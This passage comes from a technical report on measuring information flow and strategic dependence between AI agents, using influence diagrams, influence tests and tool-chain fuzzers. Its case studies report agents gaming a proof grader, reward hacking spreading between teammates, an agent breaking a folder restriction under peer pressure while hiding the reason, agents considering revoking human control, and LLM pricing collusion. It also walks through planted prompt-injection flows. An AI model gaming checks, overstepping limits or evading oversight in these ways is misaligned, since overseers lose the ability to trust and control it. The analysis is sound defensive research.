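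Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with all its checks on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. Noninterference does not rule out successful attacks, because an attack can use a flow that the policy allows.

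## Strategic dependence between agents that exchange no messages

Labels spread only where information flows, so they cannot reveal a dependence between agents that exchange no information. Rival pricing agents can depend on each other in this way. Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar mugs, and each uses an agent to set its price every Monday. The agents exchange no messages and share no tools or memory, and neither sees the other's price before choosing its own.

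Some customers compare the shops, so each shop sells more when its rival charges more. If A charges *p*_A pounds and B charges *p*_B, A's weekly sales are

*q*_A = *m* − 2*p*_A + *p*_B,

where *m* is the level of demand that week. Ignoring costs, A's profit is *p*_A × *q*_A, which is highest when *p*_A = (*m* + *p*_B)/4. The same formulas hold for B with the names swapped.

In an ordinary week *m* is 12. If B charges £4, A's best price is also £4, but if B charges £8, A's best price is £5. A's developer therefore can't work out the best price without knowing or guessing how B's agent chooses. If both charge £4, neither shop can gain by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

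### Drawing the market as an influence diagram

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, describe a way to draw such situations and a test for this kind of dependence. Koller and Milch (2001) had presented the method earlier in a symposium paper of the same title. A multi-agent influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- chance nodes, for things that no agent controls;
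- decision nodes, each belonging to the agent that makes the decision;
- utility nodes, each giving part of one agent's payoff.

An edge into a chance or utility node shows that that node's value depends on the node where the edge starts. An edge into a decision node shows what the agent can see when it decides. The edges never form a directed cycle, and none leaves a utility node.

The mug market has a chance node, *M*, for demand, two decision nodes, *P*_A and *P*_B, for the agents' prices, and two utility nodes, *U*_A and *U*_B, for their profits. Both agents see a forecast of demand, which for simplicity is always right, so *M* has an edge to each price. *M* and both prices have edges to both profits. There is no edge between the prices.

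The diagram omits the profit formula and the probability of a busy week. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses "diagram" for the structure alone and "influence model" for the structure with numbers added. The model still doesn't determine the agents' decisions until each agent has a decision rule, which specifies how it acts on what it sees. For example, A's rule could be to charge £4 in ordinary weeks and £6 in busy ones.

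### What a graph shows about dependence

The test uses d-separation, a standard method for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain other variables are known. It examines every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. What matters is how the arrows meet at each node along the path:

| Pattern | When the path is blocked at *W* |
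|---|---|
| Chain: *X* → *W* → *Y* | When *W* is known |
| Fork: *X* ← *W* → *Y* | When *W* is known |
| Collider: *X* → *W* ← *Y* | When neither *W* nor anything downstream of it is known |

If the known variables block every path between two variables, the two are independent given the known variables, whatever the probabilities. If some path stays open, they are dependent for at least one choice of probabilities.

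The mug market contains a fork, *P*_A ← *M* → *P*_B. Suppose both shops charge £4 in ordinary weeks and £6 in busy ones, when demand *m* is 18. Their prices rise and fall together, but once demand is known, A's price gives no further information about B's. The market also contains a collider, *P*_A → *U*_A ← *P*_B. Someone who knows demand, A's price and A's profit can work out what B charged.

### The s-reachability test

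Koller and Milch say that a decision *D* strategically relies on another decision *D*′ if there are two complete sets of decision rules, *σ* and *σ*′, that differ only at *D*′, and some rule for *D* is optimal under *σ* but not under *σ*′. *D*′ is then strategically relevant to *D*. For example, A's decision relies on B's because charging £4 in an ordinary week is optimal for A if B's rule is to charge £4, but not if B's rule is to charge £8.

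That check used the profit formula. The s-reachability test needs only the diagram. To find out whether *P*_A might rely on *P*_B, an analyst takes four steps:

1. List A's utility nodes that lie downstream of *P*_A. There is one, *U*_A.
2. Add a new node *R*_B with an edge to *P*_B. It stands for the choice of B's decision rule.
3. Treat A's decision and everything A sees when deciding as known. Here that means *P*_A and *M*.
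4. Look for an open path from *R*_B to a parent of *U*_A.

The edge *R*_B → *P*_B is such a path, because *P*_B is a parent of *U*_A and no known node lies on the way. The test therefore flags *P*_A as possibly relying on *P*_B and, by symmetry, *P*_B as possibly relying on *P*_A.

Small changes to the diagram give different results:

| Version of the market | Might A's decision rely on B's? | Might B's decision rely on A's? |
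|---|---|---|
| The agents choose at the same time | Flagged | Flagged |
| The agents choose at the same time, but B's price has no edge to A's profit | Not flagged | Flagged |
| B sees A's price first, and both see demand | Flagged | Not flagged |
| B sees A's price first, and only A sees demand | Flagged | Flagged |

When B sees both A's price and demand, it can choose the best reply without knowing how A set its price. When B cannot see demand, A's price is also a clue to demand, but B has to know A's rule to interpret it. A price of £6 could mean that the week is busy or that A always charges £6. In the graph, conditioning on the price opens the path through the collider *R*_A → *P*_A ← *M*, and *M* affects B's profit.

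An analyst can collect the results in a relevance graph, with an edge for each decision that might rely on another. If the graph has no loops, the analyst can work out the best rules one at a time, starting with a decision that relies on no others. The original mug market has a loop, so the analyst has to work out the two rules together.

The test can also rule out most pairs in a large system. Koller and Milch describe a road built from north to south, with landowners on both sides deciding what to build. Each owner's payoff depends on the neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road, but the owner can already see what stands immediately to the north. Each decision therefore relies only on the decisions immediately to the south and across the road. With 34 plots, only 66 of the 1,122 ordered pairs of decisions are dependencies. Their program found an equilibrium in less than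 an hour and a half by solving one pair of facing plots at a time, although the full game has 3^68 possible outcomes.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Koller and Milch prove two theorems about the test:

- **Soundness.** If one decision relies on another, the test flags the pair.
- **Completeness.** If the test flags a pair, some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph makes the reliance real.

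The soundness theorem requires care with situations that never arise. Suppose B sees A's price and demand and has a sensible reply to every price except £8, which A never charges. B's rule is optimal until A starts charging £8, so B relies on A by the simple definition, but the test does not flag this reliance. Hammond and colleagues' fuller definition includes a clause for such cases.

Completeness is easy to misread as a promise that every flagged pair is real. Write *G* for the graph, *θ* for a choice of probabilities and payoffs, Flag(*G*) for the pairs that the test flags, and Rely(*G*, *θ*) for the pairs in which one decision really relies on the other. Soundness means that, for every *θ*,

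Rely(*G*, *θ*) ⊆ Flag(*G*).

Together, the two theorems give

Flag(*G*) = the union of Rely(*G*, *θ*) over all *θ*.

The test is therefore exact for the graph but an over-approximation for any particular system, which has only one *θ*. Any test that uses only the graph and flags fewer pairs would miss a real dependence in some system with that graph.

To see a false alarm, give B's price a weight *k* in A's sales:

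*q*_A = *m* − 2*p*_A + *k* × *p*_B.

A's best price is then (*m* + *k* × *p*_B)/4. Setting *k* = 1 gives the original market. Suppose the shops turn out to serve different towns, so that *k* = 0. A's best price in an ordinary week is then £3 whatever B does, but an analyst who drew the edge from *P*_B to *U*_A before measuring *k* will still get a flag unless they delete the edge.

The flag can be a false alarm even when the edge is correct. Suppose *k* is 0 but A also rents storage space to B, for a rent that rises with B's price. A's total payoff now depends on B's price, but A's best price is still £3 because A's own price does not affect the rent. The analyst can remove this false alarm by giving A two utility nodes, one for mug profits and one for rent. The rent node is not downstream of *P*_A, so the test excludes it.

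### Changing a price and changing a rule

Strategic dependence is different from information flow. In the original market, suppose someone secretly makes B charge £8 for one ordinary week. A's profit rises from £32 to £48, but A's agent still charges £4 because nothing it sees has changed. Comparing this pair of runs therefore shows no information flow from B's price to A's. If A's developer had known about the change beforehand, they would have given A's agent a different rule, and it would have charged £5 for a profit of £50. The dependence arises when the developer chooses the rule, before either agent runs.

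The table of market versions includes the reverse case. When B sees A's price and demand, information flows from A to B every week, but B's best rule does not depend on A's rule. A list of information flows therefore cannot be used as a list of strategic dependencies.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, build this distinction into causal games, which are influence diagrams whose edges represent cause and effect. An extended version adds a node for each agent's decision rule, with edges showing which rules depend on which. An analyst can then ask about a change made after the agents have settled on their rules, such as the secret £8 price, or about one the agents know of in advance.

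One application of the method is to home insurance in the UK, where firms used to attract new customers with low prices and charge more on renewal. The financial regulator proposed making each firm charge new and existing customers the same price, and expected customers to be better off on average. In a model with two firms, both charge £206 to new customers and £244 on renewal before the rule. Under the rule, one charges everyone £288 and the other £250, and the average customer's net benefit falls from £52 to about £23.

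The firms exchange no messages, and neither sees the other's price before choosing its own, but each knows that the ban applies to both. Customers who never switch make up 28% of the model's market, and switching costs the rest £38, so the firms do better by keeping prices high than by competing for new customers. If the regulator also removes this cost, both firms charge £224 and the average benefit rises to £72. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, so these figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast. An analysis that held the firms' pricing rules fixed would have missed the effect.

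### When agents watch the market

Strategic reliance can turn into information flow once the agents observe results and choose again. Suppose A's agent keeps a record of its own sales. It can then work out what B charged:

*p*_B = *q*_A − *m* + 2*p*_A.

If A charges £4 in an ordinary week and sells nine mugs instead of eight, B must have charged £5. If A's agent expects B to charge £5 again next week, its best price is £4.25. The diagram for two weeks therefore has a path from B's first price, through A's sales, to A's second price, which makes the market a channel. A graph built from the code of A's agent would show the agent reading a sales table, but the code need not mention B.

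Observation also lets the agents reward and punish each other. If both charge £6, each earns £36 a week, more than the £32 they earn at £4. But A could earn £40.50 for one week by cutting its price to £4.50. Suppose B's rule is to charge £6 until A undercuts it and £4 from then on. If A values each week's profit at *δ* times the previous week's, with no fixed end to the market, keeping to £6 pays when

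36/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 40.5 + 32*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. This is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites the general result, known as the folk theorem, that such collusion can last only if the players are patient enough. B's threat works only because B can detect the price cut.

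According to *Institutional AI* (2026), simple learning programs that set prices independently can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. How stable these prices are depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. The paper also describes an experiment in which firms run by language models, with memory of earlier rounds, divided markets among themselves without direct communication.

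An experimenter still has to rule out other explanations for matching prices. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two pricing agents each see their own past prices, sales and profits, along with their rival's past prices. Both also receive the same extra prompt, which the experimenters improve over successive rounds. The prices can therefore affect each other through the market, but the shared prompt is also a fork that could move both prices together. Agents that real firms deploy may have less in common. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* studies whether collusion survives when agents differ, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

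### Where the diagram comes from

An influence diagram is only as reliable as the knowledge used to draw it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that their errors can lead to mistakes in a safety analysis. The problem is serious for agents built on language models. A shop might tell its agent to "stay competitive but protect our margins", which doesn't define a payoff formula, and the agent may not choose the price that best meets even that goal.

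The s-reachability test requires the analyst to specify which variables the payoff could depend on, but not the payoff's formula. If the analyst leaves out an edge, the test can miss a real dependence. A cautious analyst could assume that every agent's payoff depends on every other agent's decision, but the test would then flag every pair of agents that choose without seeing each other's decisions.

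Soundness also depends on an assumption about how agents choose. Koller and Milch assume that agents maximise their expected payoff. Hammond and colleagues also allow for agents that choose in other ways, such as settling for a good enough result, but different assumptions can produce different lists of dependencies. Their framework also assumes that every agent knows the game's probabilities and payoffs, but rival firms seldom know these.

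The method therefore suits agents with an explicit objective, such as a pricing program trained to maximise recorded profit, better than agents with only a written instruction. For less clear cases, Kenton and colleagues propose identifying agents by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the mug market, an experimenter could change how A's price affects its sales, let A's agent adapt, and see whether its pricing rule changes. This experiment would give the diagram firmer support, but the analysis would no longer be purely static.

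## What counts as a confirmed flow

Confirming a flow requires at least one actual run. A tester who reports a confirmed flow from Intake to Mailer could mean that Mailer received Intake's text, repeated it, acted differently because of it, or caused harm as a result, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A log that shows the text in the receiver's context | Mailer's context contains Intake's note |
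| Carried content | Output containing something that would hardly appear there otherwise | The email repeats a random code that the tester put in the ticket |
| Changed behaviour | A comparison of what the receiver does with different messages | Mailer writes to an address from the ticket more often when the note contains planted text |
| Harm | A record of the damage, and a reason to attribute it to the message | A stranger receives a customer's order history because of a planted ticket |

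Evidence for one claim often does not establish the others. The angry customer's complaint changed an agent's routing decision even though none of its words were copied. An email that quotes a customer's question carries content, but Mailer might have made all the same decisions without the question.

### Delivery and carried content

Delivery is the easiest claim to confirm, provided the log records what each agent read. A record that Intake wrote a note shows only that Mailer could have read it. If Mailer loads only the ten newest notes for each job, an older note can stay in the store without reaching Mailer.

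A delivered message may also contain no relevant information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that have to work out whether two connectors match. Each agent sees only one connector, which is equally likely to be either of two types. Whichever type it sees, the agent should estimate a 50% chance of a match, so exchanging estimates tells neither agent anything about the other's connector.

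Other messages repeat what the receiver already has. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes teams whose members could message one another freely. With one set of instructions, teams built on stronger models sent more messages, up to about 17 per task, but messaging didn't raise any team's score. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results. The messages may still have had an influence, since teams built on the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with messaging than without it.

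To confirm that a ticket's content reaches other agents, a tester can put a random code in the ticket and search every agent's output for it. There are about 200 billion possible eight-letter codes, so a match is almost certainly a copy, and one run can be enough to confirm the flow. However, the method finds only copied text, so it may miss a flow if Planner summarises the ticket and drops the code but keeps the request around it.

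### Signalling and listening

Well before agents used language models, researchers in multi-agent learning found that an agent could send a message without affecting the agent that received it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where an agent's behaviour changes because of another agent's messages.

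They trained pairs of agents by trial and error on simple games. In each round, both agents saw the payoffs, sent each other a symbol, and then chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, which gave each agent a reason to want to know what the other was planning. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))].

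This score is zero if the message gives no information about the action. In games with four actions per agent, the average was 0.51, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained agents in a version where a random symbol replaced every message before the other agent saw it. Their score was still 0.49, even though their messages could no longer affect the other agent.

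Each agent's message revealed its action by accident because the agent used one neural network to choose both. When the researchers used separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.12. They also measured listening directly by changing a message while keeping the game the same. In 98% of the four-action games, this made almost no difference to what the other agent did.

The support desk's logs could be misleading in the same way. Suppose Intake records in a note that a customer is angry, and Mailer's email opens with an apology. The note may have caused the apology, but Mailer may instead have got that information from Planner's message. Both the note and the email depend on the ticket, so they would tend to match even if Mailer didn't use the notes.

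Averages can also hide listening. Suppose a note about a second complaint makes Mailer more likely to offer a refund for a lost parcel but less likely to offer one for a late parcel. Averaged over all jobs, the two effects could cancel out, and the note would seem unrelated to refunds. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example from their games, so they measure listening in each game separately.

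### Influence tests

An influence test changes or removes one agent's message and measures whether another agent behaves differently. For a receiver with context *c*, an original message *m* and a replacement *m*′, the influence on an action *a* is

Δ(*a*) = Pr(*a* | *c*, *m*) − Pr(*a* | *c*, *m*′).

The tester sets the message and keeps the rest of the context fixed, so a common cause such as the ticket's tone can't explain a difference between the two probabilities. A difference means that noninterference fails for the two messages tested, but equal probabilities don't rule out a difference for another pair.

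Suppose Mailer writes to an attacker's address in 12 of 200 runs with a planted note, and in none of 200 runs with an ordinary note. The planted note's estimated influence is then six percentage points. A tester needs far fewer runs if the action almost never happens without the message. In Costello's experiment, for example, his limited account was very unlikely to gain access to a restricted ticket without the planted instructions.

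When the receiving model chooses among a few fixed answers, the tester may not need repeated runs. The method in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed, changes one message, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. This requires access to those probabilities.

The result also depends on the replacement message. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail when a tester blanks out its messages because it never saw blank messages in training. An unrelated message looks more normal but can also affect the result. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), agents answering test questions received a helper's message about a different question, which changed between 4% and 30% of their answers, depending on the agents and the test. The real message changed more answers in every case, but comparing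 it only with no message would have overstated how much its content mattered.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses seven versions of each decision to separate such effects. In some, the receiver sees its partner's real message, unrelated text, unrelated text formatted as a message from the partner, or nothing. Other versions attribute a message to the wrong agent, which shows whether the receiver responds to the words or to their apparent source.

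Artificial replacements can also make influence look too small. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this on the reasoning of single models in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten replacement sentences had little effect, as did sentences the same model had written in other contexts. The model often ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier reasoning. Sentences the model generated afresh at the same point had much larger effects. Messages between agents may behave differently, but as a precaution, the support desk's tester should rerun Intake on the same ticket without the planted text and use the new note as the replacement.

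An influence test can detect helpful influence as well as harmful influence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compared agents' answers with no message, with another agent's original message, and with a message that gave the opposite conclusion. Messages often helped agents that would otherwise have been wrong. But when an agent would have been right on its own, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers checked, the agent gave the same wrong answer as the message. Those cases are unusual because they support all four claims at once.

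### The DeepMind swarm

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which the claims did not all hold. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof.

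After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the grader would accept a proof of something trivial. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted proofs of the remaining 34 problems.

Every agent could read the library, so a static analysis would have flagged a possible flow from prover-theta to each of the other 99. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web report the same breakdown of what the agents did:

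| Group | Agents | Response to the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used it despite the rule |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and opposed those who did |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

If prover-theta was one of the nine exploiters, 13 of the other 99 agents adopted the exploit. A tester who counted only cheating would miss most of the exploit's influence, because it also changed the whistleblowers' behaviour. They audited proofs, posted warnings and filed bug reports, and one quit the simulation. They would have had no reason to do any of this without the exploit.

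The cheating also affected agents that knew nothing about it. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so unaware agents found that problems they might have solved were already taken. Information reached them through the pool of remaining problems, and a log of the agents' messages would not record that flow.

It is harder to establish why the 13 cheated. Some exploiters might have found the flaw on their own, as prover-theta did. Clark reports that some converts decided the threat of rejection was a bluff after they saw other agents' false proofs pass. Others gave up on honest work because cheats kept beating them to the problems. These agents changed their behaviour during a run in which the library and the pool were also changing. The Next Web adds that the cheating recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't distinguish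 between the causes. A comparison with runs in which agents could not see one another's proofs would help distinguish them.

### Why a control condition matters

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran controlled comparisons of this kind in 17 experiments, mostly with one model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

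A difference in behavior between teams and lone agents is not enough to confirm a flow between agents. In one experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions cheated in the first round. The record was still empty in that round, so it could not have influenced them. A later experiment traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who were not given it.

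Vaid then planted teammates' submissions in the record. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. This rate is well above that of lone agents, but the two rates come from different experiments.

The influence also outlasted the message. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. An influence test limited to the receiver's next action would have missed this.

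However, the results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. Influence is therefore confirmed only for the model tested, and a company that changes its model has to test again.

### The Check Point experiment

A receiver can also be influenced without showing it in its own explanations. Check Point, a security software company, tested this with one agent built on a frontier model. Laurmaa, who worked on the experiment as a research engineer there, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*.

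The agent worked in a simulated finance team and had to complete a report. It needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open, so it could obey only by saying that it was blocked. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the teammates' messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

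In the main experiment, teammates first agreed to follow the rule. Some then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without giving a reason or asking the agent to do the same.

| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

Eight reversals therefore had an influence of 54 percentage points. Open persuasion had the opposite effect. In a separate series, the agent broke the rule in 33% of runs without pressure, but in only 9% to 17% when teammates argued for breaking it. The teammates' arguments also influenced the agent, but in the direction the company would want.

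The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, but it never cited a teammate as the reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and in the rest it pointed to an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. A reviewer searching its explanations for signs of peer influence would have found none, even though the comparison between conditions shows a large effect.

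The comparison can't show whether the violation in a particular run depended on the reversals. If the measured rates are exact, 98 of every 100 runs with eight reversals end in a violation, and 44 of every 100 would do so without the reversals. At least 54 of the 98 violations therefore depended on the reversals, but we can't tell from a single run's log whether its violation was one of them.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other agents. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and such an agent is probably easier to influence than one that nearly always obeys. They also tested only one model in one scenario. Laurmaa ends his article by recommending a Check Point product. The scripted messages are less of a concern, because he reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were just as influential.

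### When two paths carry the same text

Influence tests can fail when information can reach the receiver by more than one path. At the support desk, Intake's text can reach Mailer either through Planner or through the notes. Suppose a planted instruction survives on both paths, and Mailer follows the instruction if it receives at least one copy.

| Planner's message contains the instruction | The notes contain the instruction | Mailer follows it |
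|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

If a tester cleans up only Planner's message, Mailer's behavior doesn't change, because Mailer still reads the notes. Cleaning up only the notes doesn't change it either. Both tests give an influence of zero, so the company might conclude that neither path needs a filter, even though the ticket controls what Mailer does.

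The usual rule for a careful test doesn't prevent this mistake. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) requires that a test change only the message being tested and keep every other path between the agents fixed. This is the right way to measure what one path adds to the others, but when another path carries the same text, the test will show that the message adds nothing.

The tester should therefore begin by changing the ticket, which affects both paths at once. If that changes what Mailer does, the tester should then clean the paths separately and together. The static graph has four routes from Intake to Mailer, but all of them enter Mailer through Planner's transfer or the notes, so the four combinations in the table are enough. The tester has to replace the text in Planner's message but leave the transfer in place, because Mailer doesn't start until Planner gives it a job.

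The Shapley value is one way to divide the influence between the paths. It averages what each path adds over every order in which the paths could be introduced. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that Mailer follows the instruction when only the paths in *S* carry it. Planner's path adds 1 to *v* if it comes before the notes and 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is ½, the same as that of the notes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CAR, a method that uses this kind of calculation to find redundant steps in agent runs.

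The Shapley values alone can't show whether the paths duplicate each other. If an attacker splits an instruction so that Mailer needs one half from Planner and the other from the notes, each path again has a value of ½. The two cases differ in the quantity

*v*(both) − *v*(Planner) − *v*(notes) + *v*(neither),

which is −1 for duplicate instructions and +1 for split ones. The difference matters to the company, because blocking one path stops the split instruction but does nothing about the duplicates.

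### Flows too rare to see

Even a well-designed test can miss a rare flow. Suppose a planted ticket makes Mailer send a customer's record to a stranger with a probability of 0.001 per run, and the runs are independent. The chance that 300 runs show nothing is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The company would probably see a clean result. But an attacker who sent the ticket 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

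A clean result does put a limit on how common the flow can be. To find it, the tester looks for the rate *p* at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

The company can be 95% confident that the flow occurs in no more than about 1% of runs, which is ten times the true rate in this example. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

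*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 300 runs that tested 2,400 agents at successive stages of a model's training. No agent revoked a human committee's control, although at every stage at least 88% considered doing so in their reasoning. If the runs were independent and alike, the rate of revocation would be below about 1% per run. The number of agents doesn't justify a tighter limit, because agents in the same run share a situation and can affect one another.

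The share of runs in which an agent reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero during training. Since behaviour can change this much between stages, the 1% limit applies to the average over the stages tested. The limit for any one stage is higher because it is based on fewer runs.

A tester needs more runs when the action sometimes happens without the message. If a message raises the rate of an action from 2% to 3%, a tester needs about 3,800 runs with the message and another 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A few dozen runs would be enough to detect the jump from 44% to 98% in Check Point's experiment.

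All these figures hold only if the conditions stay the same. The company's 300 clean runs give an upper bound on the success rate only for the ticket it tested, with the model and settings it used, and not for a different ticket that an attacker might write.

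## Testing flagged flows by running the system

A company limited to 300 test runs can use a static graph to help choose which tickets to run. In the two-stage method, static analysis lists candidate paths from a source to a sink, and a tester then writes requests that steer the system along one path at a time.

At the support desk, one candidate path goes from Intake through the notes store to Mailer and the outgoing email. To test it, the company could put a random code in a ticket, as before, and give Mailer a job that requires reading the notes. Random tickets would exercise this path only when Mailer happened to need the notes.

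The testing tools described here mostly cover chains of tools within a single agent rather than flows between agents. The problem is much the same, because in both cases a language model decides at each step what to pass on, and tools can share a file just as agents can share a notes store.

### ChainFuzzer

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe a tool that looks for ways in which untrusted input can pass through several tools and reach a dangerous operation. For example, an agent might search the web for a software patch, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer looks for such chains in five steps:

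1. **Find the sensitive tools.** It searches each tool's code for operations from a fixed catalogue, such as running commands, making network requests and querying databases. A tool counts as sensitive only if its inputs can affect what the operation does.
2. **Trace chains backward.** From each sensitive tool, it looks for other tools that could feed it. One tool's output may fit another's input, or one tool may write a file or database record that another reads.
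3. **Filter the chains.** A language model judges whether an agent would plausibly follow each chain in a realistic task, and discards the rest.
4. **Make each chain run.** A language model writes a request for the chain. If the agent departs from the chain, the model studies the record of the run and repairs the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
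5. **Test the chain.** ChainFuzzer puts untrusted test input in at the start and checks whether it affects the dangerous operation at the end.

Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agent programs:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 programs | 998 |
| Sensitive tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains left after filtering | 2,388 |
| Chains with a reliable request | 2,213 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 |

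The paper does not report how many chains the language model discarded. The 365 flaws affected 19 of the 20 programs, and 302 of the flaws required more than one tool.

The ratio of 365 to 2,388 (15%) is not the share of flagged chains that were real, because the 365 are distinct flaws and several chains may lead to the same one. A chain can also carry data without being dangerous. When the researchers checked 200 candidate chains by hand, 183 (91.5%) consisted entirely of real data dependencies. They took ten chains from each program regardless of its size, so this figure is an average over programs, and the share across all 2,388 chains may differ.

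A tester can easily mistake a real flow for a false alarm if the request doesn't lead the agent through the intended chain. On the same 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95% after repairs. Without the repairs, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 96 flaws and missed the other 269 because the tests did not exercise them properly.

The repaired requests spell out the steps an agent should take, so a confirmed flaw is one that somebody can trigger with a suitable request. The results do not show how often the flaw would occur in ordinary use.

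### AgentRaft

Some leaks need no attacker. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, study data over-exposure, which occurs when an agent passes on more data than its user wanted and the task required. Let *D*total be the data that the agent retrieves, *D*trans the data that it sends to a third party, *D*int the data that the user meant to send, and *D*nec the data that the task needs. The over-exposed data is then

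*D*OE = (*D*trans \ (*D*nec ∪ *D*int)) ∩ *D*total.

Suppose the company asks Mailer to send a depot the order number of a late parcel. The depot also needs the postcode to find the parcel, so sending that is acceptable. If Mailer includes the customer's phone number and past orders, those details are over-exposed.

AgentRaft first links any two tools where the output type of one fits the input of the other. A language model then removes the links that make no sense. AgentRaft lists every loop-free path from a tool that retrieves user data to one that sends data out, and writes five requests for each path. During each run, it tags the data that the user did not ask to send and records whether that data reaches the final tool. Three language models vote on whether the task needed that data.

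Lin and colleagues tested four agents they had built, with 121 tool functions in total. They used 6,675 real tools they had collected from an online marketplace to choose realistic kinds of agent, but did not test all of these tools. AgentRaft found 608 paths, and 347 of them (57%) exposed excess data in at least one run.

The leak rate per request was 38%. If every path had leaked at that rate, about 91% of the paths would have leaked at least once in five requests. The actual share was much lower, so some paths must leak often and others seldom or never. Five requests are too few to tell a safe path from one that leaks occasionally. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean runs, a path that stays clean five times could still leak in up to 45% of requests, so the 261 paths with no confirmed leak can't all be assumed to be false alarms.

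Lin and colleagues also measured how much the graph helped on one of the four agents, an office assistant. AgentRaft exposed 93 of 94 known leaking paths with 150 requests based on the graph, compared with 11 when it used 150 random requests and the same three judges.

The comparison supports using a graph to direct the tests, but 93 of 94 doesn't measure recall. The 94 paths match the number that AgentRaft found in its own full run, so any leak it missed there would not count. The 150 requests must also have exposed leaks at a higher rate than those in the full run, where each request tested one path and about 42% of requests to this agent exposed excess data. At that rate, 150 requests would have exposed at most about 63 paths. A company that doesn't yet know which paths leak can expect to need more than 150 requests.

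### AgentFuzz

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which looks for prompts that can reach security-sensitive operations in an agent program. Wu and colleagues classify it as a test of single tools, so it would tend to miss flaws that arise only when several tools combine.

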